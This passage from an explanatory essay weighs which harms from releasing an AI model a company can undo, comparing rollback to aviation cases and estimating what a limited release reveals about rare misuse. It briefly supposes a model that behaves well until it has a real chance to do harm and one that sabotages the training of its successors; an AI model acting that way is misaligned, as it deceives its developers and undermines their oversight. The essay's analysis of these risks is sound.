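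### Which harms a company can undo

The Challenger comparison has an obvious weakness. Nobody could call the shuttle back after its boosters ignited, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it or restore an earlier version, as airlines did with the A320's faulty software. This works well for harms that are visible and end once the faulty version is withdrawn, such as bad medical advice or faulty code. It does not help if someone has stolen or published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because copies can then run anywhere, or if the model has already given someone instructions for a weapon. The company also has to notice the problem first, which took eleven months with the classifier gap.

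Most early failures are survivable and teach developers something, as the JetBlue incident did. AI developers can learn this way when small failures come first and have the same causes as large ones, which is often true of security flaws or of a model that flatters its users. With biological weapons, the first serious failure could cause a pandemic, so developers cannot rely on learning from early failures. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19.

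A limited release can also provide evidence that laboratory tests cannot, because real users do things that testers do not think of. If a model has a million independent conversations with early users and none goes seriously wrong, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate for users like these is below about 3 in a million conversations. This is strong evidence about ordinary use but very weak evidence about rare, malicious users. If one person in a million would try to make a weapon, a release to 10,000 people has only a 1 per cent chance of including such a person, while a release to 100 million would include about 100. A limited release would also reveal little about a model that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to do harm.

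None of these replies addresses the danger behind Anthropic's November announcement. A model can speed up AI research or sabotage the training of its successors without being released. For those harms, the important decision comes before release, when the developer's own researchers start to rely on the model.
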